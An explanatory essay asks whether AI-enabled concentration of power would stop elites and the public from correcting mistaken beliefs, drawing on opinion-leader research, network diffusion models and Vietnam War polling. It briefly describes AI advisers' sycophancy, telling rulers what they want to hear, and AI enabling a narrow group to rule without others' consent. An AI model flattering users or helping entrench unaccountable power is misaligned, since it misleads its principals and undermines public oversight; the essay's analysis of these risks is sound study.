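# Would AI-driven power concentration stop societies correcting their beliefs through elites?

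## The argument that concentrated power blocks correction

Most people hold opinions on questions they have never studied, such as whether a vaccine is safe, whether a war is going well, or how a tariff affects wages. They get many of these opinions from other people. Sociologists have described a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders (often ordinary people whom others consult on a subject) and then to everyone else. Political scientists have studied how voters use elite cues, which signal where a trusted or distrusted politician stands, as a shortcut to forming a view. Relying on other people's beliefs works tolerably well as long as those people can find out when they are wrong.

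"Elite" here means the people whose positions let them shape major decisions or what many others believe: politicians, officials, executives, senior experts, and leading journalists. They make mistakes, and rivals or critics sometimes persuade them to change their minds. Some people who study AI now worry about power concentration, a shift that leaves a few people able to make society's main decisions without the consent or help of others. Much of the worry is about tyranny, but some is about belief. A narrow group with that much power might have no reason to listen to anyone, and the rest of society could come to share its mistakes.

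Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The public takes many of its beliefs from elites.
2. Elites hold mistaken beliefs too, and rivals, experts and outside critics correct some of them.
3. Elites listen to those people partly because they need them, for votes, labour, expertise or reputation.
4. AI could free a narrow group from that need.
5. The group's errors would then persist, and by step 1 they would spread.

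Step 3 deserves the most scrutiny, because if elites listen mainly out of curiosity or conscience, removing their need to listen changes little. Concentrated power alone also doesn't show that correction would stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentrated power has to explain why the available correction mechanisms fail.

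### Three channels, four failures

A correction channel is a route by which evidence or argument can reach people who hold a mistaken belief and change their minds. One channel runs from elites to the public, as when a party leader drops a false claim and supporters follow. Another runs between elites, as when a finance minister talks a prime minister out of a budget. The third runs to elites from outsiders, such as a scientist without office, a small newspaper or a crowd of protesters.

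Corrections often spread in three steps. A critic with no standing convinces one official, the official persuades colleagues, and their new position reaches the public. Critics can also address the public directly, and the public can then press the elite. But pressure only works on people with something to lose, so concentrated power threatens this route too.

A channel can fail in four ways, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

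- **The message does not arrive.** Censors stop it, secrecy hides the facts, or the people who know are afraid to speak.
- **Ignoring it costs nothing.** The elite hears the criticism perfectly well and carries on.
- **Advisers distort it.** A ruler often faces a loyalty-competence trade-off, a choice between advisers who are safe to keep and advisers who judge well. Loyal ones may soften bad news. AI advisers can add sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
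- **No rival is left to act on it.** Someone inside the system accepts the criticism but has no office, party or company from which to do anything about it.

An elite is insulated if outside reasoning does not reach it, or if it loses nothing by ignoring that reasoning. Either condition can hold without the other. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the counter-argument that autocrats repress people largely to protect their own position, so leaders sure of ruling forever would have no rational motive to restrict speech. Even if that is right and critics in such a country could publish whatever they liked, they would not change policy, because the leaders would lose nothing by ignoring them.

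Channels can also fail without a narrow group controlling them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* models governance as a loop of public input, institutional processing and feedback. It lists seven threats, including power concentration, congested bureaucracy and a flood of information. So a channel's failure is not by itself evidence that concentrated power caused it.

### When elites credit a good argument

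The economist Robin Hanson's account of elites casts doubt on step 2 even today. He argues that the perceived social consensus is mostly whatever elites seem to agree on, so an argument's influence depends on whether elites will listen to it. Many can, because they rose partly through skill at making and judging arguments, but they use that skill when it benefits them. Hanson compares this to niceness, saying that elites are no nicer than other people but are better at being nice when it is rewarded.

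Whether someone can get away with a weak reply to an argument depends on relative status. Between equals, in front of an audience that cares about arguments, a weak reply hurts the person who gives it. Against someone of much lower status, on a question where elite opinion seems to favour the higher-status side, a few vaguely relevant words are enough. Hanson reports that the same kind of person argued carefully when Hanson's position was respectable, and weakly and incoherently when it was not. Hanson also cites Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's inquiry into UFO reports, whose staff could say "swamp gas" even when it did not fit the details of a sighting. In prediction markets, by contrast, people bet on outcomes, and a trader who ignores a good argument loses money.

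This evidence is personal experience plus an anecdote, and some of the behaviour is defensible. Most contrarian positions are wrong, as Hanson grants, and a person with strong grounds for a belief needs little argument to dismiss a challenge. Still, if Hanson is roughly right, a group that stood far above everyone else would not have to give outsiders good answers. But this is awkward support for the five steps, because outsiders would already be getting a poor hearing, and concentration would have less to destroy.

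### Does needing people make the powerful listen?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson comes close to stating step 3. In the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that critics must make it hard for the powerful to continue life as usual. If you can act with impunity towards your critics, she says, "maybe you just wall yourself off from the criticism". *Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson 2015) draws this lesson from American abolition, where appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule did little to move slavery's defenders and disruptive collective action did more. One country's history is limited evidence for such a general claim. Laws protecting animals and young children also count against the strongest version of the claim, because neither group organised to win them.

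*On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of psychological research, links power with overconfidence, discounting advice and weaker perspective-taking. It also links power with less conformity to other people's opinions, which could help a leader accept an unpopular argument. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* separates social power, which is power over others, from personal power, which is autonomy and the ability to resist unwanted influence. It predicts that social power makes people seek less advice and that personal power makes them more open to it. A small group with advanced AI would have a great deal of both, so even if the prediction holds, it does not show whether the group would become more or less open to advice. Dependence on others can also make people resist correction. An official who relies on a donor, for example, has a reason to ignore evidence that would upset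 the donor.

In support of step 4, 80,000 Hours points to how many people large projects need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever directs that many people has to persuade them that the work is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce would not have to. Governments similarly depend on healthy, productive taxpayers. Automation could end that dependence too, leaving citizens with no labour to withhold in a strike. But leaders will still need people if competition spreads equally capable AI widely, or if existing institutions hold.

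### How many listeners are enough

Numbers matter separately from need. Here is an invented illustration. A criticism is sound, and each member of an elite has a probability of 0.1 of crediting it, independently of the others. The chance that one member fails to credit it is 0.9, the chance that all $n$ members fail is $0.9^n$, and so the chance that at least one credits it is

$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

If each member of an elite independently has a one in ten chance of listening to a correction, the chance that at least one of them listens is 99.5% in a group of 50 and 41% in a group of 5. The expected share of listeners is the same in both groups, but only the larger group is almost certain to include someone who will take up the point.

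One convert leads to a correction only if they persuade the others or have the power to act alone. The same arithmetic also applies to bad criticism. If each member has a 5% chance of falling for a mistaken objection, the chance that at least one does is 92% in a group of 50 and 23% in a group of 5. A large elite therefore takes up more good ideas and more bad ones, and it still needs open argument to tell them apart.

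*The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a related model. In it, each extra powerholder is another chance of getting someone strongly motivated to pursue the right values. Powerholders may also reason better about their values when equals disagree with them, whereas a lone dictator may hear only yes-men and sycophantic AI systems. Forethought guesses that most of this second benefit comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. The figures rest on rough guesses and assume that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen living humans do. Forethought concedes that real powerholders would be much more alike, especially if a close-knit group had seized power together.

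That concession matters a lot because the illustration depends on the 50 people reacting independently. If they fall into five blocs of ten, and everyone in a bloc always reacts the same way, the chance that anyone listens drops from 99.5% to 41%, the same as if there were five people. If all 50 always react the same way, the chance is 10%.

Real groups fall somewhere in between, and researchers who use panels of AI models as judges have measured where those panels fall. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard statistical formula for the effective number of independent voters:

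$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of voters. It ranges from 0, where every voter counts in full, to 1, where the whole panel counts as one voter. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure.

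The formula describes how much a majority vote gains from extra voters, so 2.2 cannot simply replace $n$ in the earlier sum. Another of Kohli's results bears more directly on whether anyone in a group will notice an error. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Later work also found that AI judges tend to share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations provided as much information as about 2.6 independent ones, with an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Both papers studied labelling tasks, which are very different from hearing out a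 critic of government policy, but a leader who consults fifty copies of one model is clearly getting fewer than fifty independent opinions.

Evidence from open-ended writing is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that repeated answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and that different models also gave similar answers. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the answers were compared with unrelated texts, which score near zero because they share no topic or format. It adds that nobody had measured how similar human answers to the same prompts would be.

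However, better judgment can make up for smaller numbers. If 22 people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of accepting a sound criticism, the chance that at least one of them accepts it is about 90%. A single adviser who accepts sound criticism nine times in ten does just as well. If AI advisers became that good, a very small elite that acted on their advice could be easier to correct than a large human elite is now.

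### Factual errors and moral errors

Events may expose a factual error. A general who wrongly expects a quick victory will learn of the mistake, and so will a minister who wrongly expects a large harvest, provided someone dares to report the result. Even an insulated elite has some reason to care about such errors, since acting on false beliefs about the world tends to spoil its own plans.

Moral errors have no such check. Anderson's example in the Prindle Institute episode is Nicolas de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, who held that slavery violated the rights of the enslaved but proposed to free most of them only after decades. Yet he demanded equal rights for women at once. Another person would have to point out this inconsistency, ideally one of the enslaved people who would have had to wait, because no failed harvest would reveal it.

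Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that much apparent moral disagreement is really factual. For example, two people may differ over legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better information would reduce this kind of disagreement, but the rest is harder to resolve. The paper adds that past victims of discrimination advanced their cause by persuading, protesting and striking, which chickens cannot do and future digital minds might be designed never to do. Errors about chickens and digital minds could therefore last even if power were widely shared.

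So step 5 is more plausible for moral errors than for factual ones. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans as permanent policy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the technologies that concentrate power could also entrench the views of the people who hold it. For instance, they could let governments search vast amounts of data for dissenters, or make very long-lasting commitments binding.

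Forethought doubts that a dictator with superintelligent advice would work out what is good and pursue it, although it met a surprising number of readers who thought one might. Politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Better advisers do not help someone who never asks whether their worldview is mistaken. This argument depends on rulers' motives, however, and 80,000 Hours allows that rulers who did care about getting ethics right might reflect more than a divided world would.

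### What would count as evidence

No one has yet observed AI freeing a group from needing other people altogether, so evidence on steps 3 and 5 has to come largely from elites that were secure, or cut off from criticism, for other reasons. Each step also needs its own test, because the steps can fail separately.

| Step | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The public follows elites | Opinions shift when trusted elites change position and the facts stay the same | Opinions follow prices, casualties or personal experience whatever elites say |
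| 2. Others correct elites | Officials change their minds after meeting an argument, and private records show that it mattered | Officials ignore good evidence, or move only after losing an election |
| 3. Need makes elites listen | The same elite listens less once it depends less on its critics | Secure rulers seek out criticism, or dependent ones ignore it |
| 4. AI removes the need | Leaders replace staff with AI, and objections from staff and voters lose their force | Leaders with the best AI still depend on workers, courts, suppliers or voters |
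| 5. Errors persist and spread | Insulated elites keep beliefs that outsiders have refuted, and the public adopts them | Events force a correction, or the public privately stops believing |

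## Opinion leaders from Erie County to Indian villages

During the 1940 US presidential campaign, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how voters make up their minds. A common view at the time was that radio and newspapers influenced each listener or reader directly. The team recruited 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio, and divided them into four groups of 600. Interviewers questioned one group every month from May to November and went back to each of the other groups only once, so the team could check whether repeated questioning changed people's answers.

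The resulting book, *The People's Choice* (1944), reported that people talked about politics with those around them more than they followed political coverage, and that the conversations were more likely to sway them. A minority followed the campaign closely in the media and discussed it with people who did not. Lazarsfeld and colleagues called this minority opinion leaders and suggested that ideas reach most of the public through them.

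The survey could not show that flow directly. Interviewers identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone about politics or anyone had asked for their advice. Because the team had sampled individuals across a county, it could not pair advisers with the people they advised. People who enjoy politics tend to read about it and talk about it, so heavy media use among opinion leaders does not prove that ideas travelled from the newspaper to them and then to their friends.

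Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz looked more closely at relationships in Decatur, Illinois, where interviewers asked roughly 800 women what and who had influenced their decisions on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. *Personal Influence* (1955) concluded that face-to-face contact mattered more than the media. A woman's influence depended on her status, the groups she belonged to and how much others thought she knew about the subject. *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery* (2020), by the sociologist Damon Centola, gives a sister-in-law and a friendly colleague as examples of such opinion leaders. The Decatur study covered only women in one town, and shopping, fashion and films provoke much less argument than a war or a vaccine.

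Several similar studies followed, each using a different method to include relationships between people in a survey of individuals. Katz (1957), in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, judged that they had largely confirmed and considerably refined the original idea. Critics replied that the media also reach many people directly. In one study that Everett Rogers cites in *Diffusion of Innovations*, two-thirds of respondents said they had learned of something through the mass media rather than face to face. Both sides could be right if people hear the news from the media and then ask a friend what to make of it.

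Most of these opinion leaders were not elites. Katz and Lazarsfeld meant people who sway those around them, which leaves out politicians, newspaper columnists and celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey. So the two-step flow only indirectly supports the claim that the public takes its beliefs from elites. That claim also depends on what the opinion leaders read and whom they trust, which research on political elite cues tests more directly.

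### Do influential people start large changes?

Someone can sway everyone they know without swaying a country. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, objected that the two-step flow never specified how influence gets from one person's circle to a whole public, and they simulated the process on a computer. In their basic model, 10,000 people choose between A and B. Everyone starts with A except one randomly chosen person. Person $i$ switches to B once the share of their contacts who hold B, written $b_i$, reaches a threshold $\phi_i$:

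$$\Pr[i \text{ adopts } B] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b_i \ge \phi_i \\ 0 & \text{if } b_i < \phi_i \end{cases}$$

At the main example's average threshold of 0.18, a person with five contacts switches after one of them does, a person with six needs two, and a person with 50 needs nine. Well-connected people can reach more others, but more of their contacts must switch before they do.

Watts and Dodds defined "influentials" as the 10% of people with the most influence. When the average person influenced three others, an influential influenced about six. Yet the cascades (chains of switching) that influentials started were barely larger than anyone else's. The network's density mattered much more. A change could not travel far in a sparse network, and too few people in a dense one would switch because a single contact had. At densities in between, almost anyone could set off a large cascade.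 Watts and Dodds compare cascades to forest fires, whose size depends on wind and dry fuel and hardly at all on the spark.

They then tried assumptions that should have favoured influential people. In one version the most influential person reached 119 others instead of 12. Influentials in that version could start cascades more than ten times the average size, but only when the network was almost too sparse for large cascades. When the simulated people belonged to groups, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average. When ideas spread like an infection, so that having more contacts made a person easier to influence, influentials gained even less from their position.

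Watts and Dodds say their models are neither realistic nor exhaustive, and they had little data on who influences whom. They also left out public figures who speak through the media, so we can't use their simulations to judge how much a president on television can sway opinion. The simulations do show that a few people can be unusually influential among their friends without deciding what the public believes.

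### Village gossips and Indonesian celebrities

The economists Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues later tested the idea on real people in two randomised trials in India, reported in *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019). In the southern state of Karnataka, they told three or five households in each of 213 villages about a free phone call that guaranteed the caller either cash or a mobile phone. One caller's prize did not reduce another's, so nobody had a reason to keep quiet. The team chose the households at random in a third of the villages, respected elders in another third, and people whom their neighbours had named as good at spreading news in the rest.

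Villages where random households received the news produced 8.1 calls on average, compared with 6.9 where elders received it and 11.7 where nominees did. The number of calls varied widely between villages, and the difference between nominees and random households was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). But the random and elder groups sometimes included a nominee by chance. Villages where at least one nominee had received the news produced 65% more calls than villages where none had (p = 0.04). The team excluded one village with 106 calls because a resident there had put up posters.

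Elders may have thought a prize draw too frivolous to talk about, so the second trial dealt with childhood vaccination. In 521 villages in the northern state of Haryana, the team recruited up to six ambassadors per village and reminded them twice a month about vaccination camps. About 18 children a month received at least one vaccine when ambassadors were chosen at random, compared with 23 when neighbours had named them as good at spreading news (p = 0.05). The paper's text puts the increase at 27%, while its abstract puts it at 22%. In villages where neighbours had named people they trusted, the result fell between these two and did not differ significantly from either.

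The nominees in Haryana were wealthier and better educated than the randomly chosen ambassadors, and more of them held some village office. Office was not the main qualification, though. In 33 other villages the team had already mapped people's social ties, and villagers there tended to name people who were well placed to spread news, even after the team allowed for leadership status and number of friends. It measured a person's position by diffusion centrality, the expected number of times that people in the village would hear a piece of news that started with that person:

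$$DC = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} (q\mathbf{g})^t\right)\cdot \mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is a table of who talks to whom, $q$ is the chance that someone passes the news to a given contact in one period, and $T$ is the number of periods. A person with few friends can score highly if those friends know many people. Villagers would not need a map of the network to rank people by this score, because Banerjee and colleagues prove that someone who counts how often each name comes up in gossip will eventually rank everyone correctly.

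In an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014) point out that people did not need to trust whoever told them about the phone offer, and that the method may not work in communities much larger than about a thousand people. The vaccination trial dealt with a more contested subject, but its ambassadors mainly told people about dates, places and which shots were due, so it does not show that a good gossip can change the mind of a parent who thinks vaccines are dangerous.

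Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, tested famous people instead. They recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities and nine organisations, with more than 11 million Twitter followers in total, and posted vaccination messages from their accounts, with permission, in 2015 and 2016. At the time, Twitter showed readers who had written a message and who had passed it to them, but nobody in between. When a follower reposted a message from a celebrity, the follower's own followers therefore saw the celebrity's name if the celebrity had written the message, but not if the celebrity had reposted it from an ordinary user. The team drew the messages at random from one pool, so it could isolate the effect of the name.

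Messages that carried a celebrity's name got 72% more likes and reposts. Some of that gap may be because different followers chose to repost the celebrities' own messages. In a smaller sample where the researchers decided who reposted, the estimate was at least as large but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Citing a source such as the health ministry cut reposts by 27%. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share messages partly to show they can recognise good information, and that a cited source takes away the chance to show it.

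Effects on belief were much smaller. The team surveyed 2,441 followers by phone after about half the celebrities had posted. About 15 extra messages in a person's feed raised the chance of recognising the campaign's hashtag by 21%, from a base of under 8%, and the chance of knowing that Indonesia makes its own vaccines by 4%, from a base of 58%. Domestic production matters to many Muslims because they know that domestic vaccines are halal. Answers to the other three factual questions did not improve. People who had seen more messages reported more vaccinations among neighbours, friends and relatives. The team found no effect on their own decisions, but the survey was too small to rule out a substantial one.

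### Why contested beliefs spread differently

Centola distinguishes simple contagions, which a person can pick up from one contact, from complex contagions, which need reinforcement from several. News of a free phone is a simple contagion, while joining a protest movement and accepting a belief that most of your friends reject are complex ones.

In one example, Centola compares two managers who hear about an unproven way of running a company. One works at a Fortune 500 firm and has hundreds of professional contacts. She hears about the method early, when almost none of them use it, and if she adopts it and it fails, they will all know. The other works at a startup and knows a few dozen people, so two or three adopters make up a noticeable share of her circle. The startup manager is likely to adopt the method first. When the Fortune 500 manager later adopts it, observers may credit her with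 a success that was already under way.

An invented network of 13 people shows how this works. Twelve of them form a ring, and each knows the two nearest people on each side. The thirteenth, the hub, knows all twelve, so everyone in the ring has five contacts. People pass on ordinary news as soon as one contact tells them. They accept a contested belief only when at least 40% of their contacts hold it, which means two contacts for someone in the ring and five for the hub. The people who start with the belief never give it up.

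| Who starts | Ordinary news | Contested belief |
|---|---|---|
| The hub alone | Reaches everyone in 1 round | Convinces nobody |
| One person in the ring | Reaches everyone in 2 rounds | Convinces nobody |
| Two neighbours in the ring | Reaches everyone in 2 rounds | Convinces everyone in 4 rounds, and the hub in the third |
| Two people on opposite sides of the ring | Reaches everyone in 2 rounds | Convinces nobody |
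| The hub and one person in the ring | Reaches everyone in 1 round | Convinces everyone in 3 rounds |

The hub is the best place to start a piece of news, but a contested belief that starts with the hub alone doesn't spread. If it starts with two neighbours in the ring, they can convince the people next to them, who convince the next pair, and the hub joins once half the ring agrees. But the last row complicates Centola's advice to start at the edge, because the belief spreads faster from a convinced hub with one ally than from two neighbours in the ring. Convincing the hub first is hard, since they would normally wait for five contacts to agree.

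A study of Chinese social media that Centola describes fits this picture. Accounts with more than 100,000 connections were the best at spreading simple content, but their politically charged messages mostly did not get beyond their direct contacts. Clusters of moderately connected users spread such messages up to five times as far. Centola says influencers easily spread ideas that fit a group's existing biases, because those ideas need no reinforcement. If so, well-connected people are better at spreading a popular error than at correcting it.

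It is less clear how many beliefs count as complex. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Study Finds Surprising Source of Social Influence*, Centola and Douglas Guilbeault used the theory to predict how a microfinance programme would spread across dozens of Indian communities. But Banerjee and colleagues report that in their own earlier work on microfinance they could not reject a simpler explanation, in which people heard about the loans from their contacts and endorsement played no role.

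Vaccination is disputed too. In *Cosmos* magazine's *Under the social influence*, Centola says influencers who call vaccines safe and effective can antagonise followers who disagree. The Indonesian celebrities spread pro-vaccine messages, and their followers' knowledge improved slightly, if it changed at all. That is some evidence against a general backlash, but many of the messages gave practical facts, such as where to get a free vaccine, and most followers may not have objected to vaccines in the first place.

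### Influencers and algorithms

Social media have made the original two steps harder to find. *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age (2005–2025)* (2025), Safran Almakaty's review of about 60 studies, concludes that ideas no longer travel in a straight line from the media to opinion leaders to everyone else. Many people pass messages on and change them along the way, and people also get a great deal directly from news sites and search engines. Almakaty still thinks the central insight holds, because other people continue to shape how the media affect us. Influencers with small, engaged followings often have more sway within their communities than one would expect from their follower counts.

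The review also treats ranking algorithms as a new kind of intermediary, since they make some voices more visible based on engagement rather than expertise. The village trials had no such intermediary. Nobody could reduce the reach of a gossip in Karnataka, but a platform's owner can do that to an influencer without telling anyone.

The review counts journalists, politicians, celebrities and well-connected private users all as opinion leaders, whereas Watts and Dodds put a blogger with a large following closer to a newspaper columnist than to a trusted friend. The difference matters here because an influencer with a million followers depends on a company for access to them, and a sister-in-law can talk to her family without one. The articles she forwards may still have reached her through the same company's algorithm.

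### What concentrated power would leave in place

In Haryana, interviews with just 17 households per village produced about 20 names of people who were good at spreading news. Nobody appointed these people, and most of their influence comes from neighbours who find them worth listening to. A narrow group could take control of a country's government, army and largest companies without removing these local opinion leaders. In the example of the ring, two of them who knew each other could start a correction without help from those in power.

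A group in power could still weaken opinion leaders in other ways. These leaders pass on what they hear, so whoever controls the news can choose much of what village gossips talk about without removing any of them. A group could also keep critics apart. Two believers on opposite sides of the ring convince nobody, and a government that could identify dissenters early might stop them from becoming neighbours. People might also start taking their questions to a chatbot instead of a well-informed friend, and one company can change what a chatbot tells millions of people.

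Persuading the public is also different from persuading the people in charge. The hub in the ring is influenced by its contacts' opinions, and the Fortune 500 manager worries about her reputation among her peers. This makes both slow to accept a new idea, but they eventually accept it for the same reason. A ruler who did not care what others thought could accept a good but unpopular idea immediately, or keep a bad one after the whole country had dropped it.

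If Simple Heart's activist blog post *Why Elites Still Matter* is right, a narrow group at the top would also leave dissenters with fewer prominent allies who might speak out first. The post accepts that famous people persuade fewer followers than most of us suppose, but argues that their public support makes an unpopular view safer to voice. It adds that a prominent defector makes the status quo harder to defend, and cites Lyndon Johnson, whose turn against segregation showed that even a Southern politician saw something wrong with it. The post gives examples but no measurements.

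## Elite cues and the Vietnam War

Studies of friends and neighbours reveal little about how far a president on television can move opinion. Richard Nixon's announcement of wage and price controls in the summer of 1971 is an unusually clear example. The policy was at odds with Republican principles, and a Columbia University survey of political activists happened to be under way at the time. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. In Gallup's polls, the public as a whole moved by only about 10 percentage points.

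The people who paid most attention to politics had changed most, which is odd if knowing more makes people harder to lead. The political scientist John Zaller offered an explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the 1992 book that contains that chapter. He tested it most fully on American opinion about the Vietnam War.

### Receive, accept, sample

The model has three steps, which Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, sets out using Zaller's own wording of the assumptions.

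1. People receive political messages. The more attention they pay to an issue, the more likely they are to come across messages about it and understand them.
2. They accept or resist what they receive. People tend to resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, such as their values or party loyalty, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
3. They sample from what they have accepted. Asked for an opinion, they average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

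The third step means that many people have no finished opinion for a pollster to record. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of someone who likes public services and hates paying for them. This person may want services cut in mid-April, when income tax is due, and expanded a few months later, after a news report about teachers losing their jobs. Interviewers asked 1,352 Americans the same question about government services in 1990 and again in 1992. Only 22% chose the same point on a seven-point scale both times, and another 32% stayed on the same side or near the middle. Some of the rest may have changed their answers only because the scale confused them.

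The first two steps determine who changes. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, writes them as a formula:

$$\Pr(\text{change}) = \Pr(\text{reception}) \times \Pr(\text{acceptance} \mid \text{reception})$$

The second term is the chance that someone accepts a message they have received. The formula multiplies the two chances, so a message won't change the opinion of anyone who never receives it or always rejects it.

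The figures below are invented. They describe people whose values incline them to reject a message, first when leaders are divided over it and then when all leaders endorse it.

| Political awareness | Reception | Acceptance, leaders divided | Change, leaders divided | Acceptance, leaders agree | Change, leaders agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
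| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

When leaders are divided, moderately aware people change their views most. People with little awareness would accept almost any argument, but they rarely hear one. Highly aware people hear nearly every argument and know which side it comes from, so they reject most of the other side's. Moderately aware people hear a fair number of arguments but don't always recognise which side they come from.

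This result depends on the figures. If highly aware people accepted half of what they heard, 45% of them would change their opinions, more than in the middle group. A louder message that reached 60% of the least aware and 80% of the middle group would change opinions in the two groups at almost the same rate, 54% and 56%.

When leaders agree, highly aware people have no cue that a message comes from the opposing side, and they change their opinions far more than anyone else. Nixon's activists were in roughly this position, since commentators of all persuasions had welcomed the controls.

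### From agreement to division over Vietnam

In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for authority to use force in Vietnam. The Senate agreed by 88 votes to 2, and nobody in the House voted against it. Over the next few years senators, journalists and eventually much of the Democratic Party turned against the war.

Zaller calls the resulting patterns of opinion the mainstream effect and the polarization effect. Caughey (2013), in the MIT lecture *Public Opinion*, defines the first as support for elites' policy rising with political awareness when elites agree, and the second as awareness driving people's views apart when elites disagree. Opinion on Vietnam moved from the first pattern in 1964 to the second by 1970, when the best-informed hawks (people inclined towards military force) and doves (people inclined towards negotiation) held sharply different views.

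A gradual split among well-informed people could mean that they were following cues, or that they were thinking the war through and reaching opposite conclusions. Zaller puts more weight on what happened to liberals between 1964 and 1966. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it, even though both groups had broadly similar values and were judging the same war. He argues that the government's case was prominent enough to reach both groups, while the newer antiwar case was still so much less prominent that only the most attentive heard it. The least informed were late both to support the war and to stop supporting it.

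This evidence is clever but has gaps. Zaller never directly measured the cues that people received. The political scientist Larry Bartels objected that some of the variables in the statistical model were not quite the right ones. Zaller agreed that they were proxies but pointed out that the liberal crossover is visible in the raw survey data. The surveys were also two years apart, so they cannot show whether well-informed liberals turned against the war before or after the Senate hearings that William Fulbright chaired in 1966, the best-known early dissent by a leading politician. Opponents of the war had already held hundreds of teach-ins (campus debates and lectures about it) in the spring of 1965.

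Enns looked at the same years with many more surveys and found a different pattern. Gallup asked 41 times whether people approved of how Johnson, and later Nixon, was handling Vietnam. Approval among people with only an elementary education rose and fell with approval among people who had been to college (a correlation of 0.87), with no sign that the less educated lagged behind.

Enns's explanation is that the balance of messages matters and their number does not. Suppose that $N_L$ liberal and $N_C$ conservative messages are in circulation, and someone receives each with probability $r$. The liberal share of what they receive is, on average,

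$$\frac{r N_L}{r\,(N_L + N_C)} = \frac{N_L}{N_L + N_C}.$$

The $r$ cancels. With 20 liberal and 10 conservative messages, an inattentive person who notices a tenth receives about three, and an attentive person who notices nine-tenths receives 27. In both cases, two-thirds of the messages received are liberal. Enns adds that people can forget the details of a news story and still remember whether it was good or bad news.

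To test this, Enns used a database of events that the *New York Times* reported and calculated the share of Vietnam events that were supportive. In 1966 and 1967, when this share rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), approval among people with an elementary education rose by 3.8 points. That estimate comes from only 14 data points.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Enns measured education, while Zaller measured political knowledge. The Gallup question was also about the president's performance, so hawks who wanted heavier bombing and doves who wanted to withdraw could both disapprove. Still, if even the least educated quarter or so of the public kept up with the news from Vietnam, Zaller's account of a public that hears about the war in stages is too simple.

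### Casualties, protest or parties?

People might also have turned against the war because so many Americans were being killed and wounded in it. The political scientist John Mueller compared support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam and found that each tenfold increase in American casualties went with a fall of about 15 percentage points:

$$\text{support} = a - 15\log_{10}(\text{casualties})$$

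The constant $a$ sets the starting level of support. Support falls by 15 points as casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and by another 15 as they rise from 10,000 to 100,000, so each early casualty reduces support much more than a later one. Particular events in either war seemed to have little effect on the trend.

The timing is compatible with casualties reducing support. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast* dates the first majority calling Vietnam a mistake to August 1968, several years into the fighting. Eichenberg's *Victory Has Many Friends* (2005) puts the low point of support at 28%, in May 1971. But cumulative casualties can only go up, so anything else that grew as the war went on, such as criticism in Congress, would fit a similar curve.

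The antiwar movement also grew during those years, but Mueller's comparison is evidence that protest did not cause most of the decline, because support for the Korean War fell in much the same way without a comparable movement. Protesters may still have mattered indirectly, by influencing well-informed liberals before many politicians spoke out or by making it easier for politicians to speak out. National polls cannot distinguish between these two effects.

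Sidman and Norpoth (2012) add another possibility, that people care whether their side will win. They used longer series of polls on Korea and Vietnam, along with rare surveys that asked about the chances of victory, and found that the prospect of victory affected support for the wars.

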